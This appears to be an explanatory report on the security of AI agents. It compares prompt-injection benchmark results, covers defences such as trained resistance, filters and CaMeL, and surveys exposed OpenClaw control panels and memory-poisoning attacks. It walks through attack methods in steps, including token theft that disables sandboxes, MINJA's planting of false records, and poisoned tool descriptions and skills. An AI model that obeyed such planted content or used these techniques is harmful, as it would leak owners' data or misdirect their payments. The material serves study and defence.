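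Mou and colleagues say that newer models are generally somewhat safer than their predecessors, but one attack style, which they call "reasoning criteria", was more successful on newer models. Its success rate was 33% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it was also higher on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.1.

DTap has 6,682 tasks in 14 domains. Of these, 2,806 have no attack, 1,878 have the user as the attacker, and 1,998 have a third party attacking a harmless user. The table covers the third-party attacks and the tasks without an attack. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, and the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK are kits for building agents.

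| Agent program | Model | Third-party attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 80.5% |
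| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 87.0% |

In Chen and colleagues' results, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 resisted third-party attacks better than Claude Code, although they call Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack. GPT-OSS-120B completed only about a third of the harmless tasks, so its apparent safety may reflect an inability to carry out the attacker's tasks.

The table shows how well attacks that succeeded on one agent transfer to others, not the success rates an average attacker should expect. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK. Chen and colleagues kept the attacks that worked and ran them unchanged on every other agent. This probably makes GPT-5.2 in the same SDK look more vulnerable than it is, because it is the closest relative of the agent used to refine the attacks. Claude Code and Gemini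 may look less vulnerable than they are, because nobody tuned the attacks to them.

The third-party attacks include poisoned tool descriptions and skills as well as hostile content in emails and documents. Chen and colleagues report these routes separately, and hostile content alone succeeded less often than the overall rates suggest. It worked in 19.7% of cases against Claude Code, 22.2% against GPT-5.4 and 26.7% against Gemini 3 Pro. Against Gemini, poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 63.4% of cases and poisoned skills in 83.3%. Agents seem more likely to follow malicious instructions in tool descriptions and skills than in emails and documents.

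An agent's vulnerability also depends on the program that runs the model. Third-party attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in the OpenAI Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw, where it completed almost as many harmless tasks. One possible reason is that the OpenAI and Google kits tend to send several tool calls at once, while Claude Code and OpenClaw send them one at a time. Chen and colleagues often saw agents in the OpenAI and Google kits carry out a harmful action and then refuse it, and they suspect that batching prevents the model from considering one result before requesting the next action.

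### What developers report about newer models

Most of the models tested in these benchmarks are no longer their developers' best. For newer models, the main evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results against two sets of attacks. The first was written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. The second set contains 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan, a security company, selected from its attack arenas of early 2026. These are designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or send money. With safeguards on, Astra's estimated chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with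 27.0% for Sol.

That is only a threefold improvement. Counting 15 attempts instead of one explains little of the difference, because converting both figures to single attempts, assuming independent attempts, gives a factor of about 3.5. A likelier explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker that wrote the first set. The outside attacks are a better guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar attackers, but Gray Swan collected them months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it.

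Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results on Gray Swan's benchmark from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time in one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2.0% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two companies did not run the same test in the same way.

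Even the ranking of models can depend on which attacks are used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for indirect attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6: 3.77% for Sol, the worst result, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. However, Sol was the most robust of the family against Gray Swan's attacks, according to a passage quoted by Schneier.

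In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In May, VentureBeat had reported that attacks on a browser agent using Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, attacks on Opus 4.8 had also failed in all 129 environments. Opus 5's result is therefore less new than the headline suggests, and it may be due largely to the software around the model. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

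OpenAI ran a different browsing test, in which an agent could find a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, though Astra engaged with the board in 27%. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would do this in ordinary use.

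### Two hundred exposures

Low rates can still add up, as they did with the fifty false invoices. At 1% per hostile observation, the chance that at least one of 200 independent exposures succeeds is

    1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. At 0.1% per exposure it would still be 18%. To keep the total risk below 5%, the rate for each exposure would have to be under about 1 in 3,900. The 200 counts only hostile observations, which for most office assistants would take far longer to arrive than 200 ordinary emails.

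Published figures for repeated attacks show that real attempts are not independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a graphical interface without safeguards. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming that every attempt is independent.

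| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, most clearly after many attempts. This is probably because attacks succeed almost immediately in some scenarios but fail in others no matter how often the attacker tries.

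Suppose hostile emails succeed against an assistant 1% of the time on average. Every email might have a 1% chance each time the assistant reads it, or one email in a hundred might always work and the rest never. If an attacker sends the same email 200 times, the chance of at least one success is about 87% in the first case and 1% in the second. If 200 attackers each send a different email, the chance is about 87% in both cases.

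The formula therefore suits an agent facing many unrelated attacks better than one facing the same attack repeatedly. It can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success rises over time. And if many firms use the same agent, a payload that reliably works against one may work against the others too, causing many losses at once.

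### Trained resistance, filters and attackers who adapt

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in tool results. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes large-scale training of this kind. The attacking model, GPT-Red, trains with a group of defending models on scenarios that specify what the attacker controls, such as part of a web page or a tool's output. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

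The requirement to finish the task matters because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. Mou and colleagues build it into training through a reward equal to the score on the user's task minus the score on the attacker's, so an agent that does nothing gets zero. They trained two small open models this way. On AgentDojo, a benchmark not used in the training, attack success against the larger model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 29.2% to 18.3%, and its score on user tasks rose from 43.1% to 52.1%. Nearly one attack in five still worked, but small models may not show the best the method can do.

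Filters change the program around the model, not the model itself. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li et al., 2026) divides them by where they act. Some control what the model reads, for example by marking outside text or removing suspected instructions. Others inspect the action the model proposes and can block it, change it or ask for confirmation. Existing hand-designed defences left attack success rates of 13% to 66% across four types of attack. The paper's system, HARD, collects runs in which the defence failed, has a language model work out which part was responsible, and rewrites that part. It reduced the success rate of indirect injection to 1.0%, while agents still did well on harmless tasks.

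The main objection to both approaches is that attackers can study a defence before they attack it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences with attacks adapted to them, and most of the defences failed. A fixed set of test attacks can't reveal this weakness because those attacks weren't designed to beat the new defence.

DTap shows that persistence makes attacks more effective. Almost all agents refused when Chen and colleagues gave them the malicious goals as plain requests, but the refined attacks produced the success rates in the table above. In OpenAI's replica of an earlier attack contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%, so relying on those testers would have missed most of the weaknesses.

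GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, watching the tool calls its messages caused, then used what it learned on the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents as well, and cancel another customer's order.

HARD's 1.0% figure needs the same caution. Ruan and colleagues tested HARD against adaptive attackers who messaged the agent directly, but the indirect injections in their tests did not adapt.

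GPT-5.6's training is a more serious answer to the objection because it used an adaptive attacker. But OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red couldn't adapt to the finished model as real attackers can. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against Astra and measure how often its attacks succeed.

There is still a good case for training agents to resist attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this kind, and few criminals could match that. Making attacks harder protects people even when a determined attacker can still succeed. But trained resistance is a poor basis for letting an agent move large sums without another check.

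### Keeping the plan away from the data

A different approach limits what hostile text can affect if the model obeys it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that separates control from data. One model plans the task without seeing any outside content, which is read by a second model that cannot act.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Northfield.

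1. The planning model receives the manager's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program:

        mail = latest_mail(from = "Northfield")
        bill = extract(mail, fields = [amount, account])
        pay(bill.account, bill.amount)

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can return only the requested fields.
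4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything the program calculates from the email inherits the email's label.
5. Before running the third line, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The firm might allow payments to accounts from its own records and require the manager's approval for an account that came from an email.

If the email tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox, the inbox isn't forwarded, because the program has no line that sends mail and the reading model can't add one. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the instruction, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the email. In the earlier example, the attacker's passage changed the plan at step 3 by adding an edit to the supplier's record. CaMeL would have finalised the plan before the assistant opened the email.

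The defence makes the agent somewhat less useful. A request to "deal with whatever is in my inbox" doesn't give the planning model enough information to write a program, because the right steps depend on what the emails contain. The same goes for working through a to-do list in a shared document. This makes the DTap attack on the calendar and the list hard to handle, because the user may want the agent to follow instructions it finds there. If the program can choose between actions based on an email's contents, the sender regains some control, though only over the choices that the program allows. CaMeL completed fewer of AgentDojo's user tasks than an agent without the defence.

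Someone also has to write the policies. Loose policies let harmful actions through, while strict ones require the manager to approve so many payments that she may stop reading the requests.

Designs that separate control from data cannot detect false data, and neither can a model trained to treat email strictly as data. If the Northfield email gives the attacker's account number, CaMeL's label records where the number came from, but not whether it is correct. The policy can stop the payment and require the manager's approval, but she needs another way to check the number, such as an earlier invoice or a phone call to the supplier.

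## Exposed OpenClaw installations

Malicious emails and web pages reach an agent through its observations. An outsider who can open the agent's control panel can attack it more directly, because the panel displays the agent's stored data and accepts commands. In January 2026, people running OpenClaw, a new personal assistant, exposed thousands of these panels to the internet.

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys. Censys saw the number of installations grow from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. The Hacker News (2026) reported that more than 149,000 users had starred the project on GitHub by early February.

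### What an outsider can read or change

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer or on a rented server, and the owner messages it through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, edit files, control a browser and send messages. A program called the Gateway handles connections to OpenClaw and serves the Control UI, a web page where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. The Gateway normally requires a token, a long secret string that works like a password.

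*Beyond the Hype*, a February 2026 report by the STRIKE team at the security company SecurityScorecard, lists the parts of the agent's state that an intruder can access. The damage depends on whether the intruder can only read that state or can also write to it.

| State | Reading it | Writing to it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history and memory | Reveals the owner's plans, contacts and habits | Gives false information to later sessions |
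| Credentials | Lets the outsider log in to the owner's accounts directly | Can connect the agent to an account the outsider controls |
| Settings | Shows which tools and safeguards are on | Can turn off confirmations and isolation |
| Scheduled tasks | Shows what the agent does and when | Can keep running the outsider's commands after the owner closes the panel |

If the office assistant ran on OpenClaw, someone with read access could copy the supplier list, and someone with write access could redirect payments to suppliers.

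In OpenClaw versions up to 2026.4.21, anyone who could reach the Gateway could read some of the Control UI's settings without a valid token, according to *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in versions before 2026.2.2. The Gateway skipped its check of the connecting device if the connection included a token, without first checking that the token was valid. An attacker could potentially gain an operator's powers, which include changing settings and giving the agent orders.

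An outsider with read access can also gain write access by finding the shared token. According to *Network exposure*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, this token gives "effectively all-or-nothing operator access", even if a request specifies narrower permissions.

### From an open panel to a takeover

MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, summarised four OpenClaw cases in February. In one of them, which MITRE (2026) dates to 25 January, a security researcher went from finding a panel to controlling the agent. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of the case record, names him as Jamieson O'Reilly and classifies the case as an exercise, not a criminal attack. It went through four stages:

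1. O'Reilly searched for OpenClaw's control page and found hundreds of panels on the public internet.
2. He read the agent's configuration file, which contained credentials for connected applications.
3. He typed requests into the chat interface, and the agent ran its skills for him.
4. Through those skills he gained root access, meaning full administrator rights, in the agent's container.

A container isolates a program from the rest of the machine, so root access inside it does not by itself give control of the whole machine. But the credentials from the second stage would work from anywhere, so an outsider could still log in to the owner's mail even if the agent were isolated.

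According to the security blog HackingPassion, O'Reilly's scans found more than 1,800 OpenClaw panels, but only eight (about 0.4%) had no authentication at all. Others may have had partial weaknesses.

Rekt News blames the open panels on misconfigured reverse proxies, which are servers that receive outside requests and pass them to another program. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the Gateway, outside requests can appear to be local. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an unofficial check of OpenClaw's code, found that the Gateway deliberately skipped authentication for local connections, so a misconfigured proxy could let outsiders connect without authentication. The project's current documentation describes a safeguard against this mistake, which makes the explanation plausible.

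### Theft of the gateway token

Owners who kept the Gateway off the internet were still vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, a publicly recorded software flaw. In *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst explains how he built the attack by combining a flaw from the company's code audit with another he found himself.

The Control UI accepted the address of a Gateway from the link that opened it. GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory, and MITRE's summary describe how an attacker could exploit this:

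1. An owner who has already logged in to the Control UI clicks a malicious link or visits a malicious page.
2. The Control UI opens with the address of the attacker's server, connects automatically and sends the stored token.
3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the real Gateway through the owner's browser.
4. With operator access, the attacker turns off confirmations and the sandbox, which restricts where commands can run.
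5. The attacker runs commands on the owner's machine.

The connection in the third stage worked because the Gateway did not check which website had started it. Keeping the Gateway local didn't help, because the owner's browser was on the same machine and could connect to it. Levin told The Hacker News that the whole chain takes milliseconds after the victim opens the page.

Version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January, made the Control UI ask the owner to confirm a new Gateway address before connecting. This stops the automatic theft in the second stage, though an owner who confirms without reading could still send the token to an attacker. Owners who updated immediately had the fix three days before depthfirst published its account of the flaw. On 3 February the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a proof of concept but no active exploitation, according to GCVE (2026).

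### Counting exposed installations

Scanning companies find OpenClaw by sending requests to large numbers of internet addresses and looking for features of its control page. Censys searched for page titles, while SecurityScorecard searched for titles and then for the page's favicon, the small icon a browser shows in a tab. Both methods can identify a control page without logging in, so a match doesn't show that an outsider could use it.

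Modat, another security company, found 1,487 machines that announced OpenClaw through a protocol meant for local networks, but it could open the control panel on only 88 of them. *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Cruz at Bitsight, reports a count of installations made over nearly two weeks. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) covers a later count by Censys.

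| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 28 January | 88 | Reachable panels on machines that announced themselves |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with one of two older titles |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Installations observed during the period |
| SecurityScorecard | About 9 February | 40,214 | Favicon matches |
| Censys, in CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Installations that responded to probes |

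The counts differ partly because they were made at different times, while people were installing OpenClaw quickly, and partly because the search terms differed. Censys's January query included titles with "Clawdbot" and "Moltbot" but not the new title with "OpenClaw", so it would have missed recent installations. SecurityScorecard's title search found 24,034 installations, far fewer than its favicon search.

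SecurityScorecard's figures also changed after publication. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 IP addresses in 76 countries on 9 February, while the company's own page now lists 42,900 in 82 countries. (An IP address identifies an internet connection, and one address can host several installations.) The page also lists 4,574 addresses from the favicon search after duplicates were removed, but its breakdown of them by hosting provider adds up to 7,122. The number of installations linked to earlier breaches rose from 549 in SiliconANGLE's account to 53,300 on the page, which is more than the page's totals for addresses or installations. These discrepancies make the detailed breakdowns unreliable, although several independent scans confirm that tens of thousands of panels were reachable.

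Penligent, a security vendor that compared the counts, traces the often-quoted figure of "more than 135,000" exposed installations to The Register, which attributed it to SecurityScorecard's STRIKE team. The figure does not appear in SecurityScorecard's report and probably came from the team's online dashboard, which updates every 15 minutes. Penligent also cites a later claim that the dashboard had passed 220,000. The 135,000 figure is therefore best understood as a count of possible targets at one moment, and it is weak evidence of how many agents an outsider could control.

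Censys found that most of the exposed OpenClaw installations it saw in January still required a token to view or use them.

### Did the default setting expose the panel?

SecurityScorecard blames the default configuration. It says OpenClaw listens on 0.0.0.0 "out of the box", so it accepts connections from every network the machine is on. The safer setting, 127.0.0.1 or "loopback", accepts connections only from programs on the same machine.

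The project's documentation contradicts this for ordinary installations, where the default is loopback. Censys also described the default as local in January. The unofficial code check confirmed the local default for version 2026.2.6-3, released around the time of SecurityScorecard's report. However, it also found that the project's Docker setup accepted connections from the wider network.

The documentation is less clear about containers. *Network exposure* says the Gateway listens on all interfaces when it detects a container, but according to another page, it stays on loopback until the owner changes the setting. Even if the Gateway listens on all interfaces, the panel is exposed to the internet only if someone also makes the container's port reachable from outside. An owner can do this by mistake because Docker's network traffic can bypass ordinary firewall rules.

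SecurityScorecard's claim may be true of some older installations. Before 26 January, the Gateway's startup check refused network access if the owner had turned authentication off. After that date, it also required an actual token or password. An installation set to use a token but without one may have passed the older check. Of the 23,505 panels whose titles SecurityScorecard analysed, 78% still carried one of the project's earlier names, so many were probably running older code.

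SecurityScorecard's claim is therefore wrong for a normal installation in February and partly right for Docker. Many owners must have changed a setting, published a port or put a proxy in front of the Gateway. The exposure is thus more a common mistake than a default, but a tool with this much access should make that mistake hard to make.

### Moltbook's database

Agent data can also leak from services that the agent uses. Moltbook, launched on 27 January, is a site similar to Reddit where AI agents post and reply to each other. In early 2026, a misconfigured database exposed agent data from the site. Restricting an OpenClaw installation to local connections did not protect against this, because the data was on Moltbook's servers.

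The difference between read and write access matters just as much in a shared database. Read access can reveal private messages or the keys that agents use to log in. Write access would let an outsider change posts that other agents later read, so a single database error could allow environment manipulation against many owners' agents. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Fortune (2026) that the spectacle of agents talking was "mostly performative", but he called it a live demonstration of known security problems. He put the number of agents at 770,000.

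### Ordinary errors, unusual access

These problems are arguably not specific to AI. People have left databases and administration panels open for decades, and it is standard practice to check passwords, restrict network access and verify where a browser request comes from. SecurityScorecard says agents create no new classes of vulnerability but inherit old ones and make them worse.

MITRE argues that OpenClaw introduces "entirely new exploit execution paths". It says it found seven techniques unique to OpenClaw, yet its table includes malicious links and container escapes, both much older than LLM agents. It also says that all the techniques had appeared elsewhere. The objection that these techniques are not new is right about how outsiders got in, but it leaves out what they could do next.

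An agent brings together access that its owner would normally keep separate. An intruder who opens OpenClaw's administration panel might get email, chat accounts, files and the keys to cloud services, whereas a photo server's panel would expose photos. A password manager also concentrates access, but unlike an agent, it doesn't read the owner's mail and decide which accounts to use.

The chat interface makes an exposed installation easy to exploit. An intruder can ask the agent to find unpaid invoices and forward them without knowing which mail program the owner uses or how it works. Training the model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages doesn't help, because the request arrives as a user message and looks like it came from the owner. The model might still refuse an obviously harmful request, but forwarding invoices is normal office work.

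In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, the company's vice-president of threat intelligence, compares installing an agent to hiring someone and giving them access to everything on the machine. The article adds that an intruder's actions through the agent may look legitimate because the agent is supposed to act for its owner. That could make a break-in harder to detect.

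There is much less evidence of losses than of exposure. Turner predicted that criminals would use exposed installations to build botnets, networks of hijacked computers. SecurityScorecard matched some addresses to infrastructure previously associated with state hacking groups, but warns that this does not prove those groups were operating there.

### Which fixes worked

The address confirmation in version 2026.1.29 blocked automatic token theft, and the startup check made it harder to put an unauthenticated Gateway on a network. The token requirement Censys observed is the best evidence that authentication protected many reachable panels. The current version also requires authentication for local connections by default and rejects traffic from proxies it can't identify, which closes the route that probably left some panels open.

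Fixes didn't protect installations that hadn't updated. SecurityScorecard says most were running older versions when it published its report, more than a week after the release. But its page lists only 35.4% as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine, so its figures don't give a clear estimate of how many remained at risk. One update wasn't enough either, because OSV lists later flaws. The unofficial code check found none of five additional vulnerability claims exploitable, but the version it examined still let outsiders read some settings without a token.

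CyberDesserts says the number of exposed OpenClaw panels fell sharply between February and the end of March, and credits public scrutiny and changes by operators. But Censys's March count was almost three times its January count. If the reported fall is based on February's headline figures, it may partly reflect a change in counting method.

O'Reilly told 404 Media that better permissions, isolation and auditing could contain a break-in, though there will always be a trade-off between what an agent can do and the risk it creates. In one of his examples, an agent that only needs to read code can't change production servers, which limits the damage even if authentication fails.

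After a break-in, the owner has to update the software, replace the gateway token and every credential the intruder could have copied, and check the settings and scheduled tasks for changes. Replacing the token stops the intruder from using the old one, but it doesn't remove any false records the intruder added to the agent's memory.

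## False memory records planted through ordinary queries

An attacker can put false records in an agent's memory without breaking into the agent. Many agents save each request along with how they handled it, so anyone who can send requests can influence what they save. MINJA (Memory INJection Attack) exploits this in agents whose users share one memory. The attacker only asks questions and reads the answers, and the false records later affect another user's request.

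### How an agent finds a record

A memory usually holds far more text than the context window, so the program has to choose what to load. An embedding model turns each record into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The program converts the new request in the same way and copies the k closest records into the context. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

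    cos(q, m) = (q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + qₙmₙ) / (|q| × |m|)

Here q is the vector for the request, m is the vector for a record, and |q| and |m| are their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose the manager asks the office assistant which account to use for Northfield. In this simplified example, each text's vector has three numbers, which measure how much the text concerns Northfield, bank accounts and deliveries. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning.

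| Text | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | (2, 2, 0) | |
| True record: the real account number, in a note mostly about late deliveries | (2, 1, 2) | 0.71 |
| False record: the attacker's account number, with a brief mention of a delivery | (2, 2, 1) | 0.94 |

The formula does not measure whether a record is true. If the program retrieves only one record, the model receives the false one, and if it retrieves both, the model has to choose between them.

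### How MINJA plants a record

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, attacked agents that store each request with the reasoning they produced for it. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the records of the most similar past requests, and the model treats them as worked examples. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data.

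1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data has moved to B's file. Dong and colleagues call this note an indication prompt.
2. The agent begins its reasoning by repeating that claim and then looks up B. The repeated claim is a "bridging step", because it connects a question about A to an answer about B. The program saves the question and the reasoning.
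3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent retrieves its own earlier record as an example and repeats the bridging step.
4. After several rounds the note is gone. The memory now contains an ordinary question about A, paired with reasoning that looks up B.
5. Another user asks about A. The false records rank highly, and the agent follows their example.

The shortening matters because the program compares requests. A long note makes the stored request less similar to the plain question the victim will ask, just as the late deliveries lowered the true record's score in the Northfield example. The shortening also removes the suspicious part of the request, leaving the false claim only in reasoning the agent wrote itself.

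### Storage and later effect

Dong and colleagues tested EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital records, RAP, which shops online, and a third agent that answers multiple-choice questions. For each row of the table, they tried nine victim-target pairs, such as two patients or two products. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions per pair with 30 or 50 ordinary requests.

| Agent and task | Model | Attack questions that produced a false record | Later victim requests affected |
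|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, patients (MIMIC-III database) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, medication (eICU database) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice agent | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice agent | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Storing a false record is easier than getting it retrieved, because the attacker controls the wording of the original question, while the victim may phrase theirs differently. RAP saves a record only when the user is satisfied with the result, but this does little to stop an attacker, who is the user judging that result.

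The last column counts requests that led to the false reasoning, whether or not they caused harm. A doctor, for example, might notice that the answer describes a different person. But the attack is hard to notice from the agent's other work. Performance on unrelated hospital and shopping requests fell by less than two percentage points on average, though the multiple-choice agent's performance fell by ten.

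### Attackers who can write to the memory

The earlier attack *AgentPoison* (2024) requires much more access. The attacker first optimises a trigger, a piece of text that moves any request containing it into a small region of the vector space, and then writes records containing the trigger directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base. These records are in the same region, so requests with the trigger retrieve them and other requests don't.

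*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) points out that MINJA does not require direct write access to the memory. AgentPoison does, and an intruder who took over an exposed OpenClaw installation would have that access. But the intruder would also have to get AgentPoison's trigger into one of the owner's requests, which MINJA doesn't require.

In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted three records that push an agent towards a risky tool, such as one that shuts down a server, when it should first inspect the logs. One record states a fact, another describes a past incident and the third gives a policy. All three concern the situation the attacker is targeting, so ordinary requests retrieve them without a trigger.

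When the agent's memory held 300 genuine records, the attack made it choose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. The tests covered ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. Three planted records of the same kind were less effective than three of different kinds (59.4% against 78.6% on one benchmark), which suggests that apparent agreement between independent sources makes the attack more effective.

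Those figures are for records written directly into memory. When the researchers delivered the records through conversation, success fell by only 9.9 points on average, even though the memory software rewrote the text before saving it. The attacker still needs a copy of that software to practise on, which is realistic for open-source agents but less so for proprietary ones.

### Agents that save and load too readily

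Most personal assistants don't share their memory between users, but they do save notes from emails and web pages that strangers wrote. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways for such content to get into memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to save something.
- The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant.
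- The program condenses a long session into a summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

The experiments tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. Both agents ran on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker could plant text in outside content but couldn't message the agent or see its memory.

| Result | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got content stored | 34.3% | 66.7% |
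| Stored content that affected a later session | 17.4% | 64.7% |
| Attacks that achieved both | about 5% | about 43% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. HERMES is about twice as likely to store the payload, but about eight times as likely to act on it later. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the programs around it.

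HERMES saves information more freely than OpenClaw and condenses its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The two agents differed most in how often they stored false facts that looked routine, at 8.3% for OpenClaw and 64.5% for HERMES. Another model might behave differently. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers also supplied the payload as labelled text instead of having the agent fetch it.

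An agent that saves everything is even easier to poison. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked personal assistants by email. In their example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, the assistant saves the address, and the user's next message to the colleague goes to the attacker. Across five agents and four models, about 98% of payloads reached the memory and about 60% were later activated.

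The attacker can't see what the user will ask, but can guess. Torres and colleagues group a public collection of business emails by topic and choose payload wording with a high average cosine similarity to the emails on the relevant topic. This makes the payload more likely to rank near the top when the user makes a typical request.

### What injection filters miss

Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection defences on these attacks. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a large model to inspect the input, caught 67.7% of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Its detection rate was 84.4% for payloads with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% for those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks didn't help. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, raised its detection rate from 38.3%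 to 47.7%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

Some records are harmless when the agent saves them and become harmful only later. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. In the office assistant, they might look like this:

- **One false record.** A note says that Northfield's account number has changed.
- **Several harmless-looking records.** One says Northfield has two accounts, another that the newer one has lower fees, and a third gives its number.
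- **A dormant record.** A note about month-end reports adds an outside address to the recipients, so it has no effect until the assistant prepares such a report.

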